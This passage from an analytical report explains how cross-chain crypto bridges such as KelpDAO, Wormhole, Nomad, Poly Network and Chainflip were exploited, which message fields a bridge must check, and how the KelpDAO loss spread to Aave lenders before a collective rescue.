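LayerZero blamed Kelp within a day, saying in its *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) that Kelp had chosen a single verifier despite advice to use several, and that its own protocol had "functioned exactly as intended". Kelp replied on 20 April that a single verifier was the default for new tokens of this kind, and that LayerZero had confirmed the defaults as appropriate when Kelp expanded to more chains (The Block, *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit*, 2026).

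In a longer memo on 5 May, Kelp said LayerZero staff had reviewed its settings in eight rounds of discussions over two and a half years without warning of a serious risk. One screenshot, which CoinDesk could not authenticate, shows a LayerZero employee saying there was "no problem on using defaults". LayerZero answered that almost all of its defaults used more than one verifier. It said the templates that listed only one pointed to a dummy verifier that rejects every message, so that developers would have to choose real ones before launch. It also said Kelp had started with several verifiers and then "manually downgraded" to one. LayerZero's May report describes a change from two required verifiers to one.

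The two sides therefore disagree about what "defaults" meant in that conversation. If the default for Kelp's chains was a single verifier at the time, the message supports Kelp's account. If it was two verifiers, the employee approved something safer than what Kelp later ran. Kelp's settings sit in a public contract, so the blockchain's records should show when they changed and which account changed them, though not what LayerZero's staff knew or said in private.

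There is better evidence that single-verifier settings were common. Kelp cited figures showing that about 47% of some 2,665 active LayerZero applications used one verifier. yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack* adds that another 45% used two and about 5% used three or more. OpenZeppelin, a smart contract auditor, agrees that single-verifier settings were widespread and appeared in LayerZero's reference materials, although LayerZero's best-practice guidance recommended several verifiers. Kelp's choice is therefore harder to treat as unusual, but being common didn't make it safe, and Kelp could have added a verifier whatever the default was.

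LayerZero and Kelp each had grounds to think the other had dealt with Kelp's setting. Sujith Somraaj, a security researcher who had previously audited LayerZero, said he had reported the same attack pattern to LayerZero's bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, and that the company rejected the report. LayerZero replied that the bounty covered the protocol, not the settings that applications choose. Kelp took LayerZero's lack of objection as a sign that the setting was acceptable.

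LayerZero later moved towards Kelp's position on one point. In a public apology on 8 May, LayerZero (2026) said it had been a mistake to let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions, and admitted that it had not monitored what the verifier was securing. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* described this as a marked change in tone. LayerZero did not withdraw its claim about who had changed the setting, and Kelp still maintained after the May report that LayerZero had approved the arrangement, according to The Defiant, a crypto news site.

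On the available evidence, Kelp and LayerZero share responsibility. Kelp controlled how many approvals its bridge required, and it relied on only one to protect hundreds of millions of dollars. LayerZero ran the verifier and the nodes that the attacker altered, and it signed for applications regardless of how much depended on its signature. Its verifier no longer signs when it is the only one required, and LayerZero is raising its defaults to at least three verifiers. The protocol itself has not changed, so an application can still rely solely on another company's verifier. Kelp has moved rsETH to a competing system run by Chainlink.

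### Chainflip's 150 validators

Chainflip, a service for swapping coins between blockchains, had a far higher threshold than any of these bridges. It pays users from shared vaults and splits the signing key among 150 validators. White reports that 100 of them must take part in each signature, and that the network replaces the key every three days. If each validator's share had an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing 100 or more would be less than 1 in 10⁹⁰.

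On 21 November 2026 an attacker emptied Chainflip's Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults of about $12.6 million, using valid signatures that the network had never requested. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026), published two days later as the first part of a longer account, says the investigation points to a flaw in a networking library, which is ready-made code from an outside developer that Chainflip's validator software used to communicate. The attacker appears to have used the flaw to run code on validators' machines and copy the key shares stored there. Chainflip says it has not fully confirmed some of these steps.

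The attacker reached the other machines by registering as a new validator with the minimum deposit. The new account never joined the group that signs transactions, but registration was enough for existing validators to accept connections from it. They have to accept these connections because a newcomer must communicate with them before it can join. This openness lets many separate parties run validators, but it also gave the attacker a route to all of them.

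If Chainflip's account is right, the 150 shares were separately owned but relied on the same software, so one flaw could expose all of them. The key was replaced every three days, which makes old shares useless and helps against an attacker who collects shares slowly over weeks. It offered little protection in this case because less than 20 hours passed between the attacker's first connection to the validators and the first theft.

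Chainflip's monitoring worked better than Ronin's, but nobody acted on it in time. An automated warning appeared eight minutes after the first theft from the Bitcoin vault and 22 minutes before the attacker emptied the Ethereum vault. The monitor was still being tested and had produced false alarms, so Chainflip had not yet connected it to the system that alerts staff. A team member raised the alarm an hour after the first theft. If the warning had reached someone who could stop withdrawals during those 22 minutes, they might have saved the roughly $4 million in dollar-linked tokens and 520 ether in the Ethereum vault. Chainflip replaced the keys and paused the network after both vaults were almost empty.

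A similar failure had hit THORChain, another network for swapping coins, in May 2026. *One bad node* (Peterson, 2026) reports that a single validator out of more than 100 took about $10.7 million. THORChain's report puts the loss at about $10 million and attributes it to three flaws in the software that validators used to sign jointly. Each flaw seemed to pose little risk alone, but together they let the attacker bypass the signing threshold. The attacker did not need to compromise most of the validators, because the weakness lay in the procedure they all followed. The attack never put funds at risk on Solana and the other blockchains THORChain served that used a different signature scheme.

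## How can a bridge pay out on a false, reused or mismatched message?

The thefts from Ronin, KelpDAO and Chainflip began with break-ins on staff computers and servers. Other bridges have lost their funds without any signing key being compromised, because the contract mishandled a message it received. Post-mortems describe four main faults. The contract may accept invalid evidence, or treat unproven messages as proven after a faulty update. It may pay twice on a genuine message. It may pay on terms that nobody approved. It may also carry out a message that changes who can approve withdrawals, which lets the attacker approve later ones.

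### Invalid evidence that passes the check

Wormhole connects Solana, Ethereum and several other blockchains, and a group of signers called guardians approves its messages. On 2 February 2022 an attacker minted about 120,000 wrapped ether tokens on Solana without depositing any ether to back them. The security firm CertiK valued the tokens at more than $320 million.

Wormhole's program on Solana had a flaw in how it confirmed the guardians' signatures. Whoever calls a Solana program supplies the records it needs, and the program has to confirm that each record is the real one. Wormhole's program relied on Solana's own software to check the signatures, then read a system record to see whether that check had taken place. CertiK traced the theft to an outdated function that never verified which record it had received. The attacker supplied a substitute, and the program proceeded as if the guardians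 had signed.

The attacker moved some of the wrapped ether back to Ethereum, which released real ether from escrow, and exchanged the rest for other coins. The next day Jump Crypto, part of the trading firm Jump, announced in a post quoted by the security company Sophos that it had replaced all 120,000 ether. Jump had a direct interest in the bridge's survival because, according to Fortune (2022), it had bought Certus One, a company that helped develop Wormhole, the previous August. Jump, rather than the token holders, bore the gross loss of more than $320 million.

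Other bridges use Merkle proofs instead of signatures. Suppose a block on the source chain contains four transfers. The chain computes a fingerprint for each one (h₁ to h₄), combines h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄, and then combines the two results into one fingerprint, the root. To prove that the third transfer is in the block, a relayer supplies h₄ and the combined fingerprint of the first two. The contract on the destination chain computes h₃ from the transfer itself, rebuilds the root and compares it with a root it already trusts. Any change to the transfer changes h₃ and therefore the root, so a false transfer should fail. This works only if the calculation includes everything the contract relies on.

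In October 2022 that condition failed at BNB Chain, whose bridge linked two blockchains in the same network. The bridge checked proofs with a shared code library that left part of some proofs out when calculating the root, so an attacker could add a false entry and still get the correct root. The attacker used two false messages to withdraw 1 million BNB (the network's own coin) each time, worth about $570 million in total.

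BNB Chain's validators then halted the entire blockchain. The project first estimated that $100 million to $110 million had already reached other chains, so most of the coins never left the network. Only 26 validators were active at the time, so they could coordinate the halt within hours. Thousands of independent validators could not easily have done the same.

The same kind of fault recurred in April 2026 at Hyperbridge, which connects the Polkadot network to other blockchains. Samiha and colleagues attribute the theft to proof-checking code that accepted an invalid Merkle proof. The attacker minted about one billion wrapped DOT, Polkadot's coin, but the realised loss was about $2.5 million. BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026) had put the loss at $242,000 nine days after the attack, so early figures for unbacked tokens can be wrong by a factor of ten.

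Forged evidence has become more common in the public record. Samiha and colleagues found it in 8 of the 19 incidents in 2026 up to the end of August, more often than any other pattern.

### An update that made every message count as proven

Nomad carried messages between Ethereum and four other blockchains. When a new root arrived from another chain, the contract waited before acting on any message under that root, so that independent watchers had time to report fraud. Nomad advertised that one honest watcher was enough to keep users' funds safe.

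On 21 June 2022 Nomad updated its contracts, and from then on its Ethereum contract accepted messages that nobody had proven. Behnke (2022), in *The Nomad Bridge Hack*, explains the cause using Nomad's post-mortem. The contract recorded which root each proven message belonged to and, separately, when each root became valid. Empty entries in these records read as zero, so an unproven message appeared to belong to root zero.

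The contract should have rejected that root, but when Nomad first set up the contract, it entered zero as a valid root with a start time decades in the past. Every unproven message therefore passed. The old start time also let these messages skip the waiting period in which a watcher could have objected.

The fullest official account is *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, a complaint against Nomad's developer by the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator. The FTC blames the interaction between the old entry and the new code. The entry was harmless before the update, which may be why nobody noticed it.

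Someone began exploiting the flaw on 1 August. Four transactions in a single block took 100 wrapped bitcoin each, and many others followed. Behnke counted 960 transactions containing 1,175 withdrawals, and the bridge's balance fell from about $190.7 million to $1,794 within hours. The Block's *Nomad's $190 million bridge exploit drew hacking feeding frenzy of 300 addresses* reports PeckShield's count of 300 addresses, though the number of people may have been lower, since one person can use several addresses.

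So many people could join in the Nomad theft because they didn't have to forge anything, whereas Wormhole's attacker had to prepare a convincing substitute for a system record. The first withdrawals from Nomad were visible on the public ledger and contained no proof, key or secret that belonged to the thief, so anyone could submit the same message with their own address as the recipient. The contract refused messages it had already processed, but a message with a new recipient counted as a new message.

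Some of the copiers took money to protect it from the others. According to the FTC, Nomad recovered assets with a nominal value of about $37.5 million out of roughly $186 million, and users lost more than $100 million.

The flaw had been live for almost six weeks, and ordinary precautions could have caught it. Nomad wrote the June update in response to a security audit, but Tong points out in *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack* that the vulnerable code was itself unaudited. The company's tests mostly confirmed that the contract accepted valid messages. A test that checked whether it rejected an unproven message would probably have exposed the problem. Months earlier, an engineer had warned the chief executive that another serious flaw had already reached users because of a lack of testing.

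Nomad was also slow to respond. The FTC alleges that the company learned of the theft from a social media user, and that its lead engineers debated whether the screenshots were fake. Nomad had no switch that could stop the bridge at once. An engineer on a plane had to pass pieces of code to a colleague by chat, and by the time they shut the bridge down, it was empty.

In December 2025 the FTC announced a proposed settlement that would require Nomad to run a security programme, submit to an outside assessment every two years and return any recovered money it still held. Because the company settled, no court has tested the FTC's allegations, but Nomad's own post-mortem describes the same technical fault.

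### Genuine messages, used again or on new terms

A thief can exploit a genuine message if a contract will accept it a second time. An unusual case arose in September 2022, when Ethereum changed its consensus mechanism and some miners kept the old version running as a separate blockchain called ETHPoW. The new chain began as a copy of Ethereum, so it included the contract for Omni Bridge, which links Ethereum with Gnosis Chain, along with the contract's balances and list of trusted validators.

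Within days, someone sent 200 wrapped ether from Gnosis Chain to Ethereum and then presented the same signed message to the copied contract on ETHPoW, which paid out another 200 coins. The signatures were genuine, and the copied contract accepted signatures from the same validators.

Omni Bridge had two protections that might have prevented this. Each contract kept a list of the messages it had already processed, but the lists were separate after the split, and the message was not on the ETHPoW contract's list. Each message also included the number of its destination chain. BlockSec, which reported the replay at the time, found that the contract compared this with a number in its own storage, and that the ETHPoW copy had inherited Ethereum's number even though ETHPoW had adopted a different one. The contract would have rejected the message if it had read the current number from the blockchain.

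The replay earned only a few thousand dollars because ETHPoW's coin was worth little. Between two chains with valuable coins, the same fault would have doubled the payout of any transfer that someone repeated.

The November 2026 attack on Ankr's bridge combined a reused transaction with false terms. An attacker submitted five withdrawal receipts that all cited the same real transaction on Optimism, a blockchain linked to Ethereum. Maldonado (2026), in *Ankr pierde 303.000 dólares al reutilizar un depósito de Optimism*, describes it as a deposit of 0.004 ankrETH, a token of the same kind as KelpDAO's rsETH. Someone had already redeemed that deposit. The five withdrawals took three minutes, and SlowMist puts the loss at about $304,500.

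The receipts listed different recipients, tokens and amounts from the real deposit, but each had a valid signature from the bridge's trusted signer. The contract on Ethereum accepted that signature as sufficient. It could have required proof of the original event and compared the payout with it, or marked the deposit as spent regardless of the terms on later receipts. Changing the terms presumably made the contract treat each receipt as new, much as changing the recipient did at Nomad.

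Nobody has explained how the attacker obtained the signatures. According to EconoTimes' *Ankr Bridge Attack Caused About $304,500 in Losses Without a Source-Chain Check* (2026), investigators have not confirmed that the signer was compromised. The signing service may have confirmed that the transaction existed without comparing its details with the receipt, or the attacker may have had the key. An attacker with the key would have had less need to cite a real deposit, which slightly favours the first explanation. If the key was stolen, the Ankr attack was partly a key theft like Ronin, and better checks by the signing service would not have helped.

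An attacker stole $11.58 million from the Verus bridge in May 2026 because its contract never checked that the value sent on the Verus chain matched the payout on Ethereum. The attacker sent a transaction costing about $10 that committed no real value and claimed a large payout. According to Merkle Science's *Hack Track*, the bridge correctly checked its signatures, its Merkle proofs and the fingerprints that bound the message together.

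Merkle Science estimates that the fix needed about ten lines of code, but SlowMist records a second theft, of about $7.54 million, through the same flaw that summer. Publishing the cause of an attack helps only if the operator fixes the flaw, and until then, other thieves can use the published details to find it.

### A message that changes who is trusted

General-message bridges can carry instructions that are far more dangerous than a payment. On 10 August 2021, an attacker took about $611 million from Poly Network by sending an instruction that changed the bridge's list of signers.

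Poly Network divided its work on Ethereum between two contracts. A manager contract received messages, checked them and carried out their instructions. A data contract held the public keys of the keepers, whose signatures the manager required. Only the manager could change those keys, but this restriction was not enough to protect them because the manager would call almost any contract that a message named, including the data contract.

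In the Poly Network theft, the attacker sent a message through the bridge's ordinary route with an instruction to replace the keepers' keys with one the attacker held. The manager contract correctly confirmed that the message had come through the bridge, and carried out the instruction. The attacker could then sign withdrawals that the contract accepted as valid, without obtaining any keeper's real key. The attacker stole Poly Network holdings on three blockchains.

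The manager was what computer scientists call a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it for someone who isn't entitled to it. The manager needed a rule limiting which actions an outside message could trigger, because checking more carefully where the message came from would not have solved the problem. Poly Network later added a list of approved contracts and functions. The attacker returned nearly all the money over the following weeks.

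Attackers still look for ways to change what a bridge trusts. One target was The Sandbox, an online game with its own token, SAND. In August 2026 an attacker used a configuration function in the game's bridge to become its sole verifier, according to SlowMist. The attacker minted unbacked SAND on two chains and withdrew about 14.74 million real SAND, worth around $675,000, from the vault on Ethereum.

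A later attack on the zkLink Nova bridge combined this fault with reuse. One of the bridge's contracts did not clear a temporary record after using it. The attacker placed a valid entry in that record, then used it to install a false root. The contract then accepted forged proofs that matched the false root. SlowMist puts the loss at $783,100. In both cases, the final withdrawals could pass the bridge's checks because the attacker had already changed the data they were checked against.

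### A sound check on a false event

A verifier can also work correctly on false information, as KelpDAO's did when altered servers reported a transfer that never happened. Samiha and colleagues classify an attack as event injection when the evidence is genuine and only the deposit or burn behind it is false.

Several relayers have caused such losses by misreading a real transaction. In August 2026 an attacker targeted the bridge between two blockchains, the XRP Ledger and Coreum, by moving the bridge's own wrapped tokens in a way that resembled new deposits. SlowMist reports that the relayers then authorised withdrawals of nearly 200,000 XRP, worth about $200,000, in 94 transactions over 97 minutes. These were multisig transactions, so each had enough approvals. More signers would not have helped if they all used the same faulty rule for recognising a deposit.

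Validators at warp.green, a bridge between the Chia blockchain and Ethereum and similar chains, approved withdrawals after an attacker passed off worthless tokens as burned wrapped USDC, losing about $93,000. On the WAX bridge, the bridge's own contract produced the false event. It accepted a negative fee, which cancelled out the charge to the attacker's account, but still logged a full withdrawal. Contracts on Solana and Ethereum released about $90,500 based on that log.

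A relayer can also correctly read a data source that reports false events. Long, a service that holds users' assets in its own vault, lost about $118,000 after an outside data provider reported withdrawals that never happened. SlowMist found no breach of Long's contracts or keys. Long rebuilt its verification and refilled the vault the same day, and users lost nothing.

These losses are mostly smaller than those from forged proofs. In the catalogue by Samiha and colleagues, the median loss is $1.3 million for event injection and $7 million for proof forgery. Ahmadvand and colleagues define the category differently and include KelpDAO. The other six incidents they include cost about $26 million in total. The loss depends on how much the bridge holds and how quickly somebody intervenes, and KelpDAO shows that the fault itself does not limit it.

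### What a message must be bound to

Many of these failures involved a message that left something open, or a contract that did not check what the message contained. Binding closes those gaps by tying an approval to one exact transfer. In a bridge that relies on signatures, the signer approves a fingerprint of the message, which should cover at least seven fields:

H(source chain, sender, unique number, asset, amount, recipient, destination)

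If programmers leave the recipient out, two messages that differ only in their recipient have the same fingerprint, and one signature approves both. The same applies to every other field. BlockSec's *~$7.04M Lost* (2026) describes a case outside bridges. GiddyDefi, a crypto investment service, lost $1.3 million because its signatures did not cover fields such as the token and the amount, which let an attacker use old signatures for new purposes. (Payment protocols for AI agents also have to prevent the reuse of genuine approvals.)

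Suppose Alice deposits 100 coins on chain A and asks for 100 wrapped tokens at her address on chain B. The bridge's contract on chain A issues message number 812. The table shows what can go wrong if the approval leaves out one field and nothing else makes up for the omission.

| Field left out | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Source chain | Someone deposits 100 free coins on a test version of chain A and collects 100 tokens on chain B |
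| Sender | Someone issues an identical message from a contract of their own, without depositing anything |
| Unique number | Alice submits the message twice and collects 200 tokens for 100 coins |
| Asset | Someone deposits 100 units of a worthless token and collects 100 valuable ones |
| Amount | Someone deposits 1 coin and collects 100 tokens |
| Recipient | Someone sees Alice's message on the public ledger, replaces her address with their own and collects her tokens |
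| Destination | Alice collects 100 tokens on chain B, then submits the same message on chain C and collects 100 more |

Allbridge, a cross-chain bridge, lost about $190,000 in August 2026 because it didn't properly check where a message came from and what it meant. An attacker used Circle's messaging service to send a message that imitated a notice that 1 million USDC had been transferred. Circle's service signed the message, but nobody had burned any USDC. According to SlowMist, Allbridge's contract credited the message as a real deposit. Allbridge treated the signature as evidence that money had moved, but it showed only that the message had passed through Circle's system.

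Assets need an exact identifier too. Ahmadvand and colleagues mention a THORChain relayer that in 2021 recognised tokens by their symbol, even though anyone can give their own token the same symbol. A bridge that carried the token BitBTC between Optimism and Ethereum had a related flaw. It did not check which token on Optimism a withdrawal came from, and this nearly caused a much larger problem.

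Blockworks' *How Twitter Helped Avert a Critical Exploit* describes how Lee Bousfield, a developer at the rival network Arbitrum, published the flaw after BitBTC ignored his messages. The next day someone tried to withdraw 200 billion BitBTC, claiming to be testing the code. Blockworks reports that BitBTC repaired the bridge within the seven days that withdrawals from Optimism took, a delay that gave the protection Nomad's waiting period was supposed to give.

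A fake chain can also use a real chain's number. In autumn 2026, scammers set up a fake version of GIWA, a blockchain that had not yet opened, and gave it GIWA's real number. SlowMist reports that people using about 1,335 addresses sent it roughly 768 ether. A bridge that identifies a source chain only by its number could make a similar mistake, so it also needs a way to recognise that chain's genuine blocks or validators.

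Including all seven fields is therefore necessary, but the contract also has to check each one against the right fact. Omni Bridge's message included its destination, but the contract checked it against an outdated number. The unique number prevents reuse only if the contract records it before anyone can submit the message again. A general-message bridge also has to limit which functions a message may call. Poly Network's message could have the correct sender and destination and still replace the keepers.

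Binding also does not ensure that a message is true. If a relayer reports a deposit that never happened, the signers can still approve a message with all seven fields filled in, and the contract will pay the stated amount to the named recipient.

### One address, two owners

A recipient's address is incomplete without the chain it belongs to. In 2022 the foundation behind Optimism agreed to provide 20 million OP, Optimism's token, to Wintermute, a trading firm that would help make OP easy to buy and sell. Wintermute supplied the address of a multisig wallet it used on Ethereum.

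The same private key controls an ordinary account at the same address on Ethereum, Optimism and similar blockchains. A multisig, however, is a contract and exists only on the chains where somebody has created it. Wintermute had not created this multisig on Optimism, so the tokens went to an address that nobody yet controlled.

Wintermute noticed the mistake and began preparing to create its multisig on Optimism. Before it could, someone else created a contract they controlled at that address and took the tokens, which were worth about $15 million to $20 million when the loss became public in June. The attacker later returned 17 million of the 20 million OP.

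The payment reached the address that Wintermute had given, and no signing key leaked. The foundation had sent two test payments first, and Wintermute confirmed that both had arrived. But a public ledger shows a payment arriving at any address, whether or not anyone can spend from it. If the foundation had asked Wintermute to send one of the test payments back, both sides would have found the problem before the foundation sent the rest of the tokens.

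## Why does a failure on one chain damage holders on others?

The KelpDAO theft used a false message about a transfer from Unichain, a blockchain linked to Ethereum. The tokens that lost their backing belonged to people on Arbitrum, Mantle, Base and several other chains, many of whom had probably never used Unichain. One escrow on Ethereum backed all their tokens, so a failure on one route could empty it for everyone.

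### One escrow behind three chains

Suppose a bridge holds 100 coins in escrow on chain A. They back 50 wrapped tokens on chain B, 30 on chain C and 20 on chain D. The bridge then accepts a false report that somebody burned 60 tokens on chain D, and the contract on A releases 60 coins to an attacker. The contracts on B, C and D still record 100 tokens in total, but only 40 coins remain to redeem them.

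| | Chain B | Chain C | Chain D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapped tokens | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Coins paid in an equal share-out | 20 | 12 | 8 | 40 |
| Coins paid if B's holders redeem first | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Coins paid if D's holders redeem first, then C's | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Together, the holders lose 60 coins in every case. If the remaining coins are divided in proportion to tokens held, someone with 10 tokens receives four coins, but in a race to redeem, the same person may receive all 10 or nothing.

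Each redemption at full price also leaves less for everyone else. After the bridge has paid out x coins, the backing for each remaining token is (40 − x)/(100 − x). It starts at 40%, falls to 33% after 10 coins and 20% after 25, and reaches zero after 40. So even a holder who would prefer to divide the coins equally has a reason to redeem at once. The operator can stop the rush by pausing redemptions, but that also traps people who need their money.

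In this example the attacker claimed to have burned 60 tokens on a chain that had only 20. Separate escrows for each chain would have limited the loss to 20 coins and left holders on B and C unharmed. A shared escrow is more convenient, because a user can burn 10 tokens on B and mint 10 on C without involving chain A. With separate escrows, the contract on A would have to receive notice of every such transfer and move coins between escrows to match.

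KelpDAO's bridge had the same weakness. According to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)*, one escrow held 116,723 rsETH for all the other chains and released 116,500 of it after a message from just one of them, Unichain. Unichain cannot have had that many tokens to send, because the escrow also backed large holdings on other chains.

The harm from such a theft falls under three headings. Direct theft is the 60 coins that the attacker takes. Loss of backing is the shortfall that token holders face because those same 60 coins are gone, so adding the two would count the coins twice. Loss of confidence is the further damage when people rush to sell or withdraw, and it can reach people whose own assets are fully backed.

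The $3.52 billion total from Ahmadvand and colleagues measures direct theft. It leaves out losses caused by panic, and it does not show whether holders, lenders or a rescuer paid in the end.

### Why the weakest deployment matters most

A token has a deployment on each chain, made up of the bridge contracts and settings that handle it there. Ahmadvand and colleagues argue that when all the deployments share one backing, the token is only as safe as the weakest deployment.

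The average failure rate across deployments understates the danger to holders. Suppose four deployments each have a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, and a fifth has a 5% chance. The average is about 1.1%, but the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999⁴ × 0.95, or about 5.4%. Eliminating the risk in the first four would only reduce this to 5%.

Settings can also differ by route, so the route from B to C may use different verifiers than the route from C to B. A token on n chains can have n(n − 1) one-way routes, which is 20 for five chains and 240 for 16.

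On 1 October 2026 the team checked 37 tokens listed on Monad, which had 190 deployments on 16 blockchains. Of the 798 routes between these deployments, 603 did not touch Monad, so someone who checked only the routes into and out of Monad would have missed three-quarters of the total, although tokens minted through any of them might later arrive there. The formula gives the maximum number of routes. The 153 deployments on other blockchains would have had 306 routes to and from Monad if every possible one existed, but the team counted 195.

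For each question, their scoring system gives a token the worst answer among all the deployments that can mint it or release its backing. If the analyzer cannot assess one of those deployments, the token gets no score. The rule is harsh because a token's score can combine weak keys on one chain with weak limits on another, and so be lower than the score of any single deployment. The October check may also have missed a token's weakest deployment, because it covered only chains that run Ethereum-style contracts and that deployment could be on Solana, which doesn't run them.

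The theft from Cyber, a network for social applications, began on Solana on 21 November 2026. According to White, an attacker minted false CYBER tokens there, used them to unlock about 5.21 million real ones on Ethereum, and swapped those for ether. The South Korean exchanges Upbit and Bithumb then suspended CYBER deposits and withdrawals, which also affected customers who had never used the bridge.

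A day later an attacker minted around 10 quadrillion ACE, the token of the gaming project Fusionist, on BNB Chain. The attacker sold the tokens on the same chain for about $1 million (a researcher who traced the money through several laundering steps estimated $1.87 million), and the price there fell to a fraction of a cent. White reports no withdrawal from an escrow elsewhere, so the known losses fell on people who held or traded ACE on BNB Chain. Fusionist asked users to stop trading ACE on that chain and to stop bridging it to others. If the bridge had kept accepting the tokens, anyone could have bought them for almost nothing and tried to exchange them for sound ones on another chain.

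### How the KelpDAO loss spread to lenders

Outside Ethereum, people held wrapped rsETH, which was backed by the rsETH in the bridge's escrow, not directly by the ether deposited with Kelp. The theft cut that escrow to 223 rsETH. Kelp then froze and recovered some of the tokens, which raised the escrow to 40,373 rsETH, enough to back 26.5% of the 152,577 wrapped tokens to be redeemed.

That number of wrapped tokens is larger than the whole escrow before the theft. The attacker probably sent stolen rsETH back through the bridge, which would have minted new wrapped tokens. Aave reports that the attacker moved funds to Arbitrum, and the attacker's accounts there deposited about 36,000 rsETH, close to the increase. If the attacker did send rsETH back, the resulting wrapped tokens were mixed with everyone else's and had the same claim on the escrow.

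Selling so much rsETH at once would have sharply lowered its price. The research firm Delphi Digital notes that the attacker instead used it as collateral on Aave, a lending service run by smart contracts. Aave's users supply assets for others to borrow, and each borrower deposits collateral worth more than the loan. The attacker deposited 89,567 rsETH, valued at $221 million, and borrowed about $193 million, nearly all of it in WETH, a token version of ether. Aave's contracts accepted the rsETH because the tokens were genuine.

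The attacker had little reason to repay. If the collateral became worth less than the loans, the shortfall would be bad debt, and the people who had supplied the WETH would lose money. Aave's emergency team began freezing its rsETH markets at 18:52 UTC, 77 minutes after the theft, according to Aave's *rsETH incident* (2026). The freeze blocked new loans against rsETH but could not undo the loans the attacker had already taken.

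Other lenders rushed to withdraw. Within hours, all the WETH and all of the main dollar-linked tokens on Aave's largest markets were out on loan, so the remaining lenders could not get theirs back. On 20 April, less than $20 of unlent WETH was left on each of five chains. Aave also had a reserve against bad debt, which users funded by staking WETH in return for rewards. The owners of about 80% of that WETH had already given notice to withdraw, and Aave's advisers recommended pausing the reserve to keep the money there.

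Some of the people affected had never owned rsETH. One user on Aave's forum had supplied ether on the Base chain and could neither withdraw it nor get a date for its release. Another pointed out that the official estimates of bad debt left out what lenders lost because their funds were locked and earned less interest.

Lido's *Kelp Incident Review* describes how this kind of harm reached EarnETH, a pooled fund offered by Lido, a service for staking ether. The fund had borrowed heavily against rsETH, and it closed to deposits and withdrawals for 27 days. Nobody knew what rsETH was worth, so letting some users leave at the old price would have pushed losses onto those who stayed. The fund ultimately lost about 144 ether because interest rose on its other loans. Lido acknowledges in the review that its risk model had covered losses on rsETH itself but not this knock-on effect.

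### Who should bear the loss?

In its first statement, *Incident Response · April 19, 2026*, Kelp DAO told holders on Ethereum that their backing was safe and that they didn't need to do anything, and told holders on other chains to wait for a way to migrate. The deposited ether was untouched, but holders on Ethereum would still lose money if Kelp later shared the loss among all holders. The next day, Aave still described whether Kelp would do so as an open question.

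Aave's report modelled both outcomes. The first spreads the missing 112,204 rsETH over all holders. With an original supply of 629,689, this cuts every token by 112,204 / (629,689 + 112,204), or 15.1%. The second leaves the whole loss with holders outside Ethereum.

| | All holders share the loss | Only holders outside Ethereum bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in value of rsETH on Ethereum | 15.1% | None |
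| Cut in value of rsETH on other chains | 15.1% | 73.5% |
| Aave's bad debt | $123.7 million | $230.1 million |
| Share of lenders' WETH missing on Mantle | 9.5% | 71.5% |

The missing backing was worth about $277 million at Aave's prices in both cases, but lenders would bear roughly 45% of it in the first and 83% in the second. The difference comes from the margin between each loan and its collateral. Suppose a borrower owes $95 against rsETH worth $100. A 15.1% cut leaves $84.90 of collateral, so the lender is about $10 short, while a 73.5% cut leaves the lender about $68 short. When the loss is spread, the small margins on many more loans absorb part of it, and much of it also falls on holders who had not borrowed.

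Bridged rsETH was especially likely to be in a lending market. Arbitrum's *ATM Council Updates* reported 65,826 rsETH on that chain, about 95% of it in Aave.

Commenters on Aave's forum disagreed about what a holder on Arbitrum owned. One argued that Kelp and LayerZero had both described rsETH as a single supply with equal redemption rights on every chain, so favouring holders on Ethereum would break Kelp's terms. Others said that users of cheaper chains had accepted the bridge's risk. Everyone should share the loss if wrapped rsETH is a claim on all of Kelp's ether, but holders outside Ethereum should bear it if the token is a claim on the escrow alone. Buyers can't tell from a token's price which claim it carries, and most would have had to read the issuer's documents to find out.

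### How the escrow was refilled

Kelp never had to choose, because a group of crypto organisations called DeFi United agreed to cover the shortfall. On 24 April, TokenLogic (2026), in *[ARFC] rsETH Incident Funding Update*, set out the plan for holders of Aave's token to vote on. After Kelp's recovery, the escrow was still short by about 120,000 ether.

| Planned source | Ether |
|---|---|
| Stolen ether that Arbitrum's Security Council had frozen | 30,766 |
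| Collateral from the attacker's loans on Aave and another lender, Compound | 14,168 |
| Donations pledged so far | 14,570 |
| Loan from Mantle | up to 30,000 |
| Aave's treasury | 25,000 |
| Still to find | about 5,500 |

TokenLogic described 152,577 rsETH as the amount stolen, but Aave's report gives that figure as the number of wrapped tokens. The mistake overstates the original loss and the share of it that the recoveries covered, but it does not change the gap.

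The frozen ether was available only because a committee, Arbitrum's Security Council, could intervene. The council used an emergency upgrade on 21 April to stop the attacker from moving the ether, according to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*. The law firm adds that the relief fund had secured more than $300 million by 30 April.

Aave also could not recover the collateral through an ordinary liquidation, because the attacker's loans were still just within its limits. The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026) reports that Aave used a governance process to change the rsETH price in its contracts, which made the loans count as underwater. Aave then seized the collateral on 6 May.

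Six days later Kelp and Aave announced that they would put 117,132 rsETH into the escrow over two weeks, The Block's *Kelp DAO, Aave to resume rsETH operations* (2026) reported. They did it in stages because the bridge's new security measures were still unproven in use, according to The Block's *DeFi United unveils plan to restore rsETH*. Lido says the effort eliminated the shortfall.

The rescue moved the cost from rsETH holders and Aave's lenders to the organisations that paid for it. Lido paid about 2,644 ether, including the 144 that covered EarnETH's loss. Aave paid 25,000 ether, worth about $57.5 million, or nearly a third of its treasury. It had a commercial reason to pay as well as a charitable one, because without the rescue its own markets would have been left with at least $124 million of bad debt.

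Several token holders thought Aave was paying for other people's negligence. Robby Greenfield, replying to TokenLogic, blamed Aave too, for letting users borrow up to 93% of the value of a token that depended on a single verifier. He wanted stricter collateral rules before any money left the treasury. Another commenter answered that the rescue could not wait and that Aave could change the rules while it was under way. Greenfield's criticism is fair, since the single-verifier setting was public and Aave's lenders had no practical way to price the risk. A lower limit would have reduced what the attacker could borrow against stolen tokens, though it would not have protected the escrow.

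### Fantom after Multichain
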